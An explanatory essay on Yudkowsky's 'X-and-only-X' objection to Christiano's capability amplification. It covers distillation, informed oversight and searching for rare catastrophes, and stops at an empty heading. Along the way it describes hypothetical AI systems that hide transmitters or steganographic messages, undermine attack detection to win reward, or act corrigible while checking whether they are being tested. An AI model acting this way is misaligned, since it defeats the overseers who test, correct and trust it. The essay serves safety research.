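# The "X-and-only-X" problem: Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's capability amplification

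## The plan that Yudkowsky was criticizing

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "X-and-only-X" problem in building safe AI in 2018. Developers can easily test and train a system for some property X, but they want a system optimized for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky raised the problem in a critique of capability amplification, Paul Christiano's method of getting a more capable system by having many copies of a weaker, trusted agent work on a question together.

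Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Christiano was then a researcher at OpenAI. Both worked on alignment, which roughly means getting an AI system to try to do what people want, and both had in mind systems far more capable than any person. People can check and correct a weak system's work, but it is much less clear how they would correct a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

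### Maximizing a score and copying a demonstrator

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. They take a neural network with many adjustable numbers and choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's output, with a lower score meaning better output by the chosen measure. Training then repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to reduce the loss. The loss function therefore encodes what the developers are testing for, and training does not correct features of the network that don't affect the loss.

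To train a question-answering system by imitation learning, developers collect questions together with a demonstrator's answers. The loss is the average of −log p(a | q), where p(a | q) is the probability that the network assigns to the demonstrator's answer a on question q. This loss is lowest when the network gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrator would. In reinforcement learning, the network has no demonstrated answers to match. It generates its own, a person or a program gives each one a reward, and training increases the average reward. This reinforces any answer that scores well, including answers that no person would have thought of.

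This works very well for board games, where the score is who won. Most of what people want has no such score, so developers use a substitute. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system that maximizes how satisfied its users say they are. Reported satisfaction may track real benefit well enough until a system optimizes it hard. The system can then do best by keeping up false appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings.

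Copying a demonstrator avoids much of this. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018), a summary of Christiano's plan and one of the two texts that Yudkowsky was answering, explained that imitation keeps a system within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk (though not to zero) but also rules out doing much better than the human. Christiano wanted to produce a system far more able than its demonstrator through training steps that are each about as safe as imitation.

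### How the loop works

Cotra writes H for the human and A[t] for the model after round t. H first trains A[0] to do the task as H would do it. A[0] is no cleverer than H, but it is much faster, and H can run as many copies of it as the computers allow. H then takes on a question that is too hard for A[0], breaks it into pieces, gives the pieces to copies of A[0] and puts their answers together. This is the amplification step, and Cotra calls the whole group, human plus copies, Amplify(H, A[0]). The group is slow and expensive, but its answers are better than any one copy's. Next comes distillation: developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the group would have answered. H now works with copies of A[1], and the process starts again:

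A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

One of Christiano's examples shows the splitting on a small scale. Suppose the current model cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. H asks one copy how people measure solubility, and it answers that they see how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. H asks another copy how much salt dissolves in a litre and gets 360 grams. A third copy gives 2 kilograms for sugar. H compares the two figures and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble. The question and the final answer then go into the training data for the next model, which learns to answer such questions without splitting them. H can then use the new model's answers to work out harder questions.

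In theory, the gains compound quickly. Suppose that H consults two copies of the latest model in each round, that every distillation is perfect, and that the initial model is useless, so H effectively works alone in the first round. The first distilled model is then equivalent to one person. The second is equivalent to H plus two copies of the first, or three people. The third is equivalent to seven people, and the nth to 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds, the model is equivalent to more than a million people, although no round involves more than one person and two copies of a model.

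Christiano and colleagues published the first experiments in October 2018, five months after Yudkowsky's critique. They tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for H because, OpenAI explained, a real human would have introduced complications. The loop learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers did, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The results showed that the loop can be stable without an outside score to guide it, which was not obvious beforehand. Christiano and colleagues said their experiments did not show whether people can split up messy real-world problems in this way.

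The use of imitation attracted Yudkowsky to the plan. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran, the new model imitated the group's answers. For many important uses, though, they suspected that they would derive a reward from the group's judgments and train the model to maximize it, which is reinforcement learning again. Hubinger (2020) later listed the two variants separately in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and called the imitation variant "imitative amplification".

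### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

A well-known system already worked similarly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had one function that predicted good moves from a board position and another that estimated who would win. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) says that the program ran 1,600 steps of tree search for each move, guided by both functions, and chose its move from the result. The network was then trained to predict what the search would choose. As its predictions improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

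In Christiano's terms, AlphaGo Zero's tree search is amplification and the training of its network is distillation. Most reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, and nobody knows how to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Developers could instead follow AlphaGo Zero's example, starting from a way of improving decisions and applying it repeatedly. If the improvement also preserved alignment, they would end up with a system that was both powerful and aligned. Christiano thought that a tree search pursuing a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a well-meaning agent think for longer might.

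Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, read the same example differently. He argued that AlphaGo Zero stays on course because the search ends in a crisp formal test of who is winning. He imagined a Go network without such a test that picks somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs on from there, and the process repeats. If running the original network longer eventually stops helping, the whole procedure stops helping too, because there is no outside score to measure whether play is improving. On this view, amplification can get only as far as the starting agent would if it could think indefinitely. Christiano accepted that limit but thought it was high, since people, even those with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers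 to the questions that matter.

The analogy has another weakness. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out that people often don't distinguish between alignment and capability in a Go program and measure success on a single axis, so a program that wins more games has improved. AlphaGo Zero is therefore decent evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can build skill, but almost no evidence that they preserve a system's aims.

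### What was supposed to keep it safe

Christiano's argument was about where misalignment comes from. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he wrote that it "isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it results from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select hard for something other than what people want. He aimed to build weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a process, and repeat. He did not claim that a group of aligned agents must itself be aligned. Yudkowsky spent some time arguing against that claim, but he called it a straw version and said he expected Christiano to agree with him, which Christiano did.

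Yudkowsky gave an example of how the combining could go wrong. In a large enough group, members who each follow simple instructions could in effect be running a search for whatever makes them report the most approval. If the search is much smarter than they are, Yudkowsky would expect it to find ways of tricking them, so the group as a whole would work against its members even though each of them means well. Christiano did not dispute this either. Amplification works only if people can gain ability without setting off that sort of search, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into small, harmless pieces. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them.

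Cotra listed conditions that seemed necessary for the plan to work, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must not introduce misaligned optimization or lose anything important that H values. Amplification must also reliably avoid introducing misaligned optimization. Finally, at least some people must be capable enough to work their way up to any problem, given sufficient time and help. Cotra noted that the plan relied on abilities that nobody yet had. For distillation in particular, Christiano was counting on additional tools, including informed oversight, which would give a smarter overseer insight into the reasoning of the model being trained.

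A LessWrong commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, and brought up the ordinary trouble that employers have with employees. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was the goal and that he had never claimed more. There was no finished design, though much of the exchange reads like an attack on one.

### The critique and its other objections

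Yudkowsky wrote the critique on March 16, 2018 and described it as basically unedited. MIRI (2018) posted it on its blog on May 19, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. Christiano's comments appear in the text directly after the passages they answer. Yudkowsky warned at the start that he could not promise to state Christiano's view in a form Christiano would accept, and that he might be attacking a "straw misunderstanding" of it. Christiano did disagree with how Yudkowsky presented his current views, but he thought the difficulties were real and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them.

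Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another one worse, and that he could see no single concrete version of the plan that survived all of them. Apart from X-and-only-X, these were his main objections:

- A group of aligned agents may form an unaligned whole, because in what Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" (after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules he does not understand) no member sees what the whole is doing, and so no member's good intentions can guide it.
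- Agents that each live for one day, and can get as far as algebra in that day, may never reach an idea like Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who lacks calculus, unless they blindly operate a smarter machine.
- Weeding out untrustworthy imitators by comparing a million of them, an approach that Christiano had once floated and had since grown pessimistic about, would make the system about a million times slower.

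On the second of these, Christiano predicted in the LessWrong comments that people could probably learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as mere cogs. He expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader checked back after two years, Christiano said that the demonstrations had not appeared and that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

The X-and-only-X problem arises at distillation. Even if the group works exactly as Christiano wanted and gives clever, well-meant answers, developers still have to train a new model on those answers. They can measure how closely the model's answers match the group's and train on that measurement, but they can't tell from a close match whether the model is also optimized for something else.

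## Yudkowsky's argument: a test for X does not test for "only X"

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky gave the X-and-only-X problem as one example of what he expected to go wrong with ordinary reinforcement learning. He had not yet written it up elsewhere, and he covered it there in only a few paragraphs. Developers want an output optimized for X and only X, with no subtle, harmful Y. A formula applied to the output can confirm X but may be unable to rule out Y, because Y need not change anything the formula measures.

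In Yudkowsky's example, developers ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can test whether the program solves scrambled cubes, count its moves and combine the results into a loss. Y is that the program also uses the computer's memory to send GSM phone signals. Memory circuits give off weak radio waves as data move through them, so a program can in principle transmit by reading and writing with the right timing, even on a machine with no radio.

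Suppose the loss is the share of cubes left unsolved plus the average number of moves divided by 100. Two programs each solve the same 1,000 cubes in an average of 22 moves, but one of them also transmits. Both have a loss of 0 + 0.22 = 0.22, so the test does not distinguish them. Testing on another million cubes would not distinguish them either, as long as both programs make the same moves.

A developer who suspects a radio signal can set up an antenna and add its reading to the loss. X is then "solves the cube and sends no radio signal", but the program might still leak information through fan noise or contain a flaw that someone could exploit later. Yudkowsky's requirement covers every hidden Y, including those nobody has thought of. He did not formally define "only X".

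### What training does about Y

Suppose that doing Y makes a program slightly worse at X. The transmitting program spends some of its computing time on the signal, has less left for finding short solutions, and averages 22.1 moves. Its loss is 0.221, only 0.001 higher than the silent program's, so training slightly favours the silent program. Training may still leave the transmitter in place if removing it would make the solver worse before making it better. A drawback that the loss does not measure, such as extra electricity use, creates no pressure to remove the transmitter.

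Y can also help with X. If the signal reaches an outside computer that sends back better solutions, the transmitting program might average 20 moves and have a loss of 0.20. Training would then select for transmitting, and a developer watching the loss would see only that the program had become better at solving the cube.

When Y doesn't affect the loss, whether it appears depends on where the search began and which programs it tried. A working phone transmitter is unlikely to appear by accident, so this case is worrying mainly if something capable chooses the program for its own reasons. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI writes the program, and an AI with a use for a transmitter could include one without lowering its score.

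Christiano described this differently. In his usage, reinforcement learning optimizes an agent only for X, but this can easily produce an agent that itself optimizes for Y. The agent's actions are then optimized for both X and Y. This account attributes the problem to the agent's own optimization and explains why Y need not resemble X.

Yudkowsky had used human evolution to make a similar point in an interview with Sam Harris, which a commenter quoted under the critique. Natural selection favoured whatever spread copies of genes, yet it produced people with hundreds of goals, none of which is to spread as many copies as possible. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem exists but not how hard it is, because nothing in evolution was designed to prevent it. Developers can at least look for situations in which X and other possible goals would lead to different behaviour, and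 train on those.

### The head start for an unsafe team

Developers who ignore this problem have an advantage. If they want X, however unsafely, they can build a program that recognizes X, use its output as the loss, and start training at once. Developers who want X and only X have no simple loss to write down, and must solve new basic problems before they can trust the result. Better hardware and training methods help the first group immediately, but the second group still has to work out what to measure.

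Yudkowsky counted the problem among the added difficulties of alignment, but did not call it unsolvable. He thought it extremely plausible that these difficulties together would add two years to development, though he did not derive the figure. The delay matters because he expected competing projects, and another team may build something dangerous before a careful team finishes.

### Exact and inexact copies

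Exact imitation would avoid this problem. A network with the lowest possible imitation loss on every question would hide transmitters in its programs exactly as often as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator never does this, developers don't need a list of Ys to check, because exact imitation excludes every Y that is absent from the demonstrator's behaviour. Training an agent to maximize the same person's approval does not guarantee this. Yudkowsky called the use of exact imitation to avoid the problem the central interesting idea in capability amplification, and it was why he remained excited about Christiano's work.

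An exact copy of a person also has that person's faults. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, reasonably aligned, and to trust either with enormous power because he expected him to give it back. One commenter thought this assumption was dangerous and that nobody could prove it. The commenter added that if developers chose people by their professed values, everyone else would have a reason to fake those values.

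Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible and did not rely on it. The protection that remains with an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original, and Yudkowsky considers several possibilities.

The copy might be close to the original by a numerical measure such as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two outputs. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear very quickly in this case if a clever adversary chose the differences. A limit on their total size still lets the adversary put them where they do the most harm, and a few altered characters in a long program can be enough to cause harm.

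Yudkowsky also illustrated how small the differences could be. He imagined an amplified group whose members exchange the equivalent of a quadrillion messages, and supposed that an attack on a billion of those messages could corrupt the final output. A hostile imitator would then need to shift only one millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones. This would raise the imitation loss by −log(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about 0.000001 per message.

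Comparing the imitator with real people exposes it just as slowly. Each sample of human behaviour multiplies its odds, relative to a faithful imitator, by 1 − 10⁻⁶. A million samples reduce the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes about seven million. Each sample in this scheme requires a person to think for a day. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples would expose each bad imitator, but he called the mathematics tricky and did not explain the method.

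Yudkowsky thought a copy that "behaves exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber" would give a pretty good guarantee against hidden phone transmitters, because a slightly slower Christiano has no more desire to hide one than the original. But this holds only if the lower intelligence is the copy's only inexactness and developers know that for sure. This condition is hard to meet. Developers can measure that a copy does somewhat worse than the original on a set of problems, but to know that it differs in no other way, they would have to solve an X-and-only-X problem about the copy.

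The loosest standard is a Turing test, which the copy passes if a person questioning it cannot tell it from a human. This test gives no guarantee against any Y that people can't detect, and in Yudkowsky's view those include a great many lethal ones. For the same reason, he did not think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs and rejecting the bad ones.

A commenter thought this conflated deliberate deception with ordinary error. If Christiano would never disguise a harmful plan as a harmless one, the commenter argued, then a copy that did so would contain a gross error, which a very faithful copy would not. A very faithful copy would still have other undetectable imperfections, but the commenter was not convinced that these were much to worry about. The argument works if fidelity means having the same character and motives, but not if it means a low average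 loss, because in Yudkowsky's calculation an imitator can be hostile and still differ from the original by one part in a million.

### The dilemma

Developers might respond by making the imitation as exact as they can, but Yudkowsky argued that imitating something exactly is generally harder than surpassing it. Building a Go program that beats Shuusaku, a celebrated Japanese master, is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shuusaku's own, because far more ways of playing would beat him than would match his style. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without paper and pencil, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities as well as its own.

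By this reasoning, an AI that passed a strong version of the Turing test would probably be smarter than any person. To copy people perfectly, it would need to be able to represent systems equivalent to whole human brains, and Yudkowsky could not see how such an AI could be anything but a superintelligence. Capability amplification requires even more, because after the first round the AI must imitate groups of people and copies working together.

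This creates two difficulties for a plan that needs exact copies. Other teams may be able to build dangerous AI well before anyone can build an AI that imitates humans accurately enough. The imitator would also be a powerful unaligned AI, and capability amplification can't be used to align it because the method needs the imitator to start. Developers would have to keep it under extreme isolation. Yudkowsky thought they could not even let it choose which questions to ask about human behaviour and would have to train it on a fixed set of examples. Alternatively, they could align the imitator some other way first, but the plan does not provide a method for doing so.

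Developers could instead accept a looser copy, which a weaker and safer AI might manage. Yudkowsky worried that they would have to loosen the standard so much that the thing being copied was no longer very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned. The looser standard would also no longer rule out Y. Even copying people with an IQ of 90, each thinking for one day, seemed to him to require a very powerful AI if the copies were to stay sensible and well-meaning inside an enormous organization.

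One commenter questioned the step from "very good at imitation" to "dangerous". A learning system searches for hypotheses that fit its data, and it can improve in speed, accuracy and the complexity of what it handles without developing a goal of escaping. The commenter pointed to systems that already predicted stock prices better than people and showed no sign of trying to escape. Those systems are weak evidence about one that can model whole people, but Yudkowsky's argument does depend on the step. He showed that exact imitation takes great ability and assumed that a system with this much ability would not be safe by default.

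Christiano wanted imperfect copies that make plenty of mistakes but contain no harmful optimization. He hoped to check for harmful optimization with a smarter overseer and with methods for ruling out rare catastrophes. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Yudkowsky set out what would change his own mind. He let D stand for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows and called the resulting copies D-imitations. DD-imitations are D-imitations of amplified groups that are themselves made up of D-imitations. He would start to take a practical interest in capability amplification if he believed all of the following:

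1. Developers can build AI able to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. The copies reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the imperfections.
3. Together, the copies are capable enough for a "pivotal act", meaning an action that decisively improves humanity's position, and the good intentions of the members govern what the whole group does.
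4. Developers can get faithful imitations, either from a single AI that they trust or from many AIs that they mostly do not.

The X-and-only-X problem most directly affects the second condition, since a copy can match a good person on every test and still contain something the person lacks. On the fourth condition, Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust one AI that powerful would not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. A scheme built from untrusted AIs would have to work with few human samples, perhaps from only 100 carefully chosen people, and could slow the system down by only about 20 times, not a million. Christiano was stricter about speed and thought even a scheme with a tenfold slowdown would be almost totally doomed.

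### Two objections from readers

Two objections in the LessWrong comments go to the definition itself, and both propose a better choice of X.

The first commenter accepted that a simple yes-or-no reward on a single task causes a problem. But suppose that developers had a model that accurately predicted how much people value any event in the world, and used its predictions as the reward. People do not want hidden Ys, so the model would give hidden Ys negative scores and the AI would work to avoid them. In the cube example, a penalty of 0.05 for secret transmissions would raise the transmitter's loss to 0.27 and leave the silent program's at 0.22. The commenter admitted that such a model would be very hard to build, but thought that building it would require better predictions in complex domains, which researchers were already working on, rather than solutions to new basic problems. If so,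 the safe team's disadvantage would be smaller than Yudkowsky supposed.

This assumes that the model is accurate about every event, including events that people would not notice. A model that receives only the list of moves must give the two solvers the same score, however well it represents human values. Developers would also have to train the model, presumably on human judgments about a limited set of cases. They could test whether its scores match human judgments on those cases, but they need them to match in all cases. An AI that maximizes the model's score will tend to find cases where they don't match. Developers therefore face the same difficulty with the reward that they had with the AI. Even if the reward is accurate, Christiano's point still applies that training on a reward can produce an agent with other aims.

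The other objection was that X need not capture human values at all. A commenter suggested making X "be a competent, catastrophe-free, corrigible act-based assistant". A corrigible system does not resist correction, and an act-based one tries at each step to do what its operator would approve of. The operator would not approve of a cube solver that secretly transmits, so the assistant would try hard not to produce one. The operator could have the assistant develop the technology for running human minds on computers, let the uploaded people solve the safety problem properly, and then shut the assistant down.

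If an AI really had this X, most harmful Ys would be ruled out by definition. The commenter saw that the difficulty would then be training an agent that actually has the property and not just an approximation of it. The commenter thought this could turn out to be straightforward or really hard, though still much easier than giving an AI human values. There was also a risk that an assistant that met the description while more directly optimizing some Y would unintentionally manipulate its operators.

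Christiano's supporters could answer that an approximation is enough. He thinks there may be a broad basin of corrigibility, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible as its overseers correct it. Imperfect imitations would then be much less of a threat. Zhu, in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, suspected that the broad basin instead contained agents that seem corrigible until they are able to turn on their overseers. Such an agent might spend 99% of its thinking on acting corrigibly and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it was still being tested. Here X is seeming corrigible, which developers can train for, and Y is the hidden 1%.

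Zhu thought things might be fine if the overseer could reliably detect this kind of thinking, but did not see how they would be if the overseer examined only the agent's stated reasons. Christiano replied that the overseer could also probe how the agent would behave in hypothetical situations, and look inside the agent to help find the situations that mattered.

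## Christiano's answer: find the hidden Y with a smarter overseer

Because Christiano did not count on exact imitation, he needed another way around the X-and-only-X problem. He argued that if training optimizes an agent only for X, and the agent itself then pursues Y, the agent must reason about Y internally. A cube solver with a hidden transmitter may earn the same score as one without, but the AI that hid the transmitter had to work out how to do it, and developers might be able to find that reasoning. Christiano proposed to look for it first with informed oversight, which would let a smarter overseer recognize when the agent chose an action for the sake of Y. Worst-case techniques would then find the situations in which the agent would take such actions, or show that there are none.

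He considered both steps hard and essential, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. The worst-case techniques replaced his earlier idea of comparing a million imitators, which he had given up partly because he thought a million would not be enough.

### Rewarding an agent that knows more than its overseer

In the formal version of informed oversight, an agent A chooses an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). (This y is unrelated to the unwanted Y.) The action's true value to the overseer is U(y). In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) asks that B(y) be an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. When this holds, the action A expects to earn the most reward is also the one it expects to be most valuable to the overseer.

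Christiano's original example was an agent that makes art, with an overseer who wants original work but can't recognize plagiarism. Suppose the agent can paint an original picture worth 6 or copy an obscure masterpiece, which is worth only 1 because it is a copy. The overseer scores the original picture 6 and the copy 9. The agent has information about what it copied, so it can predict the overseer's mistake, and training on the reward favours copying. A cleverer overseer may do no better, because the agent has to remember only one picture, while the overseer would have to search every picture the agent might have seen.

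Steganography, or hiding messages inside innocent-looking material, is closer to Yudkowsky's phone transmitter. An overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures have them, so it must reward both kinds equally, just as the loss in the Rubik's Cube example was the same for both solvers. jessicat also gives a mathematical version that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The overseer wants a random string of bits, but the agent can instead choose a secret input, run it through the function and hand over the output. The output looks random, and the overseer would have to reverse the function to find out that it is not.

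Some cases are easier. If an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, the overseer may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to a full solution, but the agent can prove it does by showing the rest. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of the same article, points out that hidden messages are different because decoding one proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. Likewise, an overseer can refute "X and only X" by finding one Y but can't confirm it by listing things that turned out to be absent.

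The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its action. Christiano suggested training a second agent to explain the first one's choices and having the two share weights, the adjustable numbers of a neural network. Both would rely on much of the same internal computation, so the explainer would also have access to whatever the artist had worked out about the source of its picture. Developers would still have to train the explainer to report this truthfully. Christiano later said the overseer needs to understand what facts the model "knows", which is less than understanding everything the model does.

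### Wei Dai's questions

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often commented on Christiano's proposals, did not see why any of this was necessary. Dai asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose reason it didn't understand. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but amplification could improve the overseer later.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. An overseer that rejected them all would hold the agent back. By the time amplification had made the reasons clear, there would be better actions that worked for even more obscure reasons. He was also unsure what the rule would mean in practice, since any action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't. If the overseer instead accepts actions because similar ones have worked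 before, the agent may again know something about them that the overseer does not.

Dai also asked for a story in which the agent deliberately causes trouble. Christiano imagined a person who wants an AI to protect a computer system and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI searches for actions that will lead the person to conclude nobody attacked, and undermines the mechanisms that would have detected an attack. The AI can know more than its overseer because it was trained on a great deal of data. The overseer can study the same data, but isn't guaranteed to extract everything the AI did.

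These examples involve reinforcement learning, and Dai wondered why Christiano needed it if the new model could imitate the amplified group. Christiano replied that imitation would need informed oversight too, because an imitator can also develop an internal optimizer with its own aims. He wanted to keep reinforcement learning available so that his systems could compete with those of less careful developers. He said that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. This is in tension with his remark to Yudkowsky that a tenfold slowdown would be almost totally doomed.

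In another thread, Dai described a case that reading the agent's thoughts might not catch. Training could favour a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. The agent would not be trying to deceive anyone, so an overseer looking for hostile plans would find none. Another commenter suggested inspecting the whole training history, finding the point before the attack developed and retraining from there. This works only if training changes the model gradually enough for some earlier overseer to notice, and Dai was not sure that future training methods would be that gradual.

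### Searching for rare catastrophes

An overseer can judge only the actions it is shown, and an agent that behaves well a billion times may still do something irreversible the next time. Christiano thought this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible. He narrowed the problem by separating benign failures, in which a system is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it uses its intelligence to do something bad. Developers would need to find a model that never produces an output that a strong overseer would judge catastrophic. He listed three existing lines of research that might help, and said he was an outsider to all of them.

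In adversarial training, developers train an adversary to search for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and train the model on whatever the adversary finds. But some failures will be too hard to find. Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 16th would take about 18 hours, the 26th about two years and the 36th more than 2,000 years. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure and will eventually produce situations the adversary never reached.

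Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, but Christiano was more worried about the specification, because nobody can formally define what counts as catastrophic. Developers could use a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification, since it would not have to run after deployment. They could also build up trusted models through successive rounds of amplification, although they would still need one for the first round. A more technical option was to give the adversary a larger set of permitted attacks, chosen to make it easier to prove that the adversary fails. Christiano did not think any of these options was satisfactory by itself.

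Transparency means looking inside the model. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behavioural tests that humans always solve the problems they are given. If they could read human minds, they might learn that the humans worked only because they expected to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. Christiano thought developers could find something similar in a neural network, because training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that also runs on the training data, where developers can watch it.

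Developers who train against every fault they see may remove the faults they can understand and leave the rest. Christiano therefore thought that a team unsure of its methods should treat even one potential catastrophe it finds as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, welcomed work on all three but doubted that they could deliver guarantees, because the adversary has to find every way of failing and missing even one could allow a catastrophe. Shah thought the specification problem seemed to rule out verification unless developers combined it with other methods, and that consulting the overseer often enough would take too many resources. Transparency seemed to improve safety without ruling out any failures. Christiano replied that verification might add little overhead if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard.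 Not plotting against anyone, for example, is easy to satisfy, since even a network with random weights does so. This reply eases the concern about resources but does not resolve Shah's doubt about guarantees. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano was optimistic about all three approaches while MIRI was pessimistic, and that he could change his mind after seeing whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

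### Keeping the overseer ahead

Both steps need an overseer smarter than the agent, and amplification is supposed to supply one. In Cotra's notation, the group Amplify(H, A[t]) oversees the training of the next model, A[t+1], and should be more capable than that model. The group evaluates the model's answers and searches for inputs on which the model would behave malignly. If the model passes, copies of it join the group that oversees the next model.

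One commenter pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that training ensures only that the group does well on average. The group might find the faults in almost every possible model and still miss those in its actual successor. Christiano's answer was to keep giving the group the task of checking the current model and to make that task about half of its training, so that a group that kept failing at it would have a poor average. He hoped to conclude that the model is benign at most steps, but the commenter asked whether "most" was good enough. If the process has more than 100 steps, the model could be benign at 99% of them and still be malign at one, and that malign model would help to oversee its successors.

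Christiano did not claim that the group would succeed. He wrote that if there is no way to train a model so that someone can certify it as benign, "then we are just screwed anyway".

### "We train for X and get X"

Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments on an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda. He complained that Christiano repeatedly reasoned "We train for X and get X", when he should expect something that mostly conforms to X but has "a bunch of weird squiggles". He meant places where the learned behaviour departs from the intended behaviour on inputs that look ordinary. Researchers already knew of small squiggles in image classifiers, which they could make fail by changing a picture in ways a person would hardly notice. Yudkowsky expected such faults to survive any affordable increase in computing power, and thought that some could grow into optimizers with aims of their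 own.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the trainer would stay neutral. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, has no plans for the network it produces, but he thought developers could not assume the same of any process powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thought from labelled examples. If Christiano meant to use one AI to train the next, the first would come out of gradient descent full of squiggles and would not be a neutral judge of its successor. The first AI would also have to be very capable from the start, because a person of average intelligence would not manage to build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

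Yudkowsky did not think that inspecting the agent's reasoning would avoid the difficulty. People learn to play Go partly by developing intuitions they can't put into words, so an overseer would have to judge steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". He argued that anyone who could check such steps for properties that add up to an aligned intelligence would already know enough to build one directly.

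Christiano replied that he was nearly always talking about training by gradient descent, and that he did not need the model to match the intended behaviour exactly. He wanted a model that never fails in a way people cannot recover from, with a wide safety margin around anything irreversible. Developers would keep training it on the strange inputs it actually met. He guessed that adversarial training would eventually make classifiers robust, given large enough networks and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

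This lowers the standard from "X and only X" to "X and nothing catastrophic", which is easier to meet and may be enough. One commenter doubted that developers could separate the two for an AI doing something as large as helping to prevent nuclear war, which consists of many small decisions. Voting among copies can correct independent mistakes, but if the AI's understanding is wrong in some general way, the copies will all make the same mistakes.

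Christiano compared the disagreement to one about cryptography. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was arguing that each time eavesdroppers get more powerful computers, protecting messages from them takes a lot of extra work. Christiano hoped to write a library with an adjustable security parameter. Getting it to work and scaling it up the first few times would be laborious, but after that people could raise the parameter as computers improved. He put the chance that alignment is a task of this kind at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it is not. Both therefore allowed that alignment might well need continual repair, and Christiano said that even full agreement on this point would leave him far from MIRI's position.

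In the thread under the original critique, Christiano had given another reason for hope in reply to Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. He thought training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about a precise goal. He saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with methods they already knew. They would also have an overseer nearly as smart as the creature it was training, whereas Yudkowsky's side tended to assume a huge gap between the two.

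Yudkowsky's remarks under the FAQ suggest why this did not reassure him. He argued that deference is unnatural for a mind and unlikely to last as the mind becomes more intelligent. He compared a deferential mind to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) but reasons well about everything else. Such a mind could probably exist, but training on examples of people pretending that 51 is prime would be a poor way to get one. The breeding of docile animals is little evidence that deference would last, since none of the animals became much smarter than its breeders.

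### From oversight to backdoors

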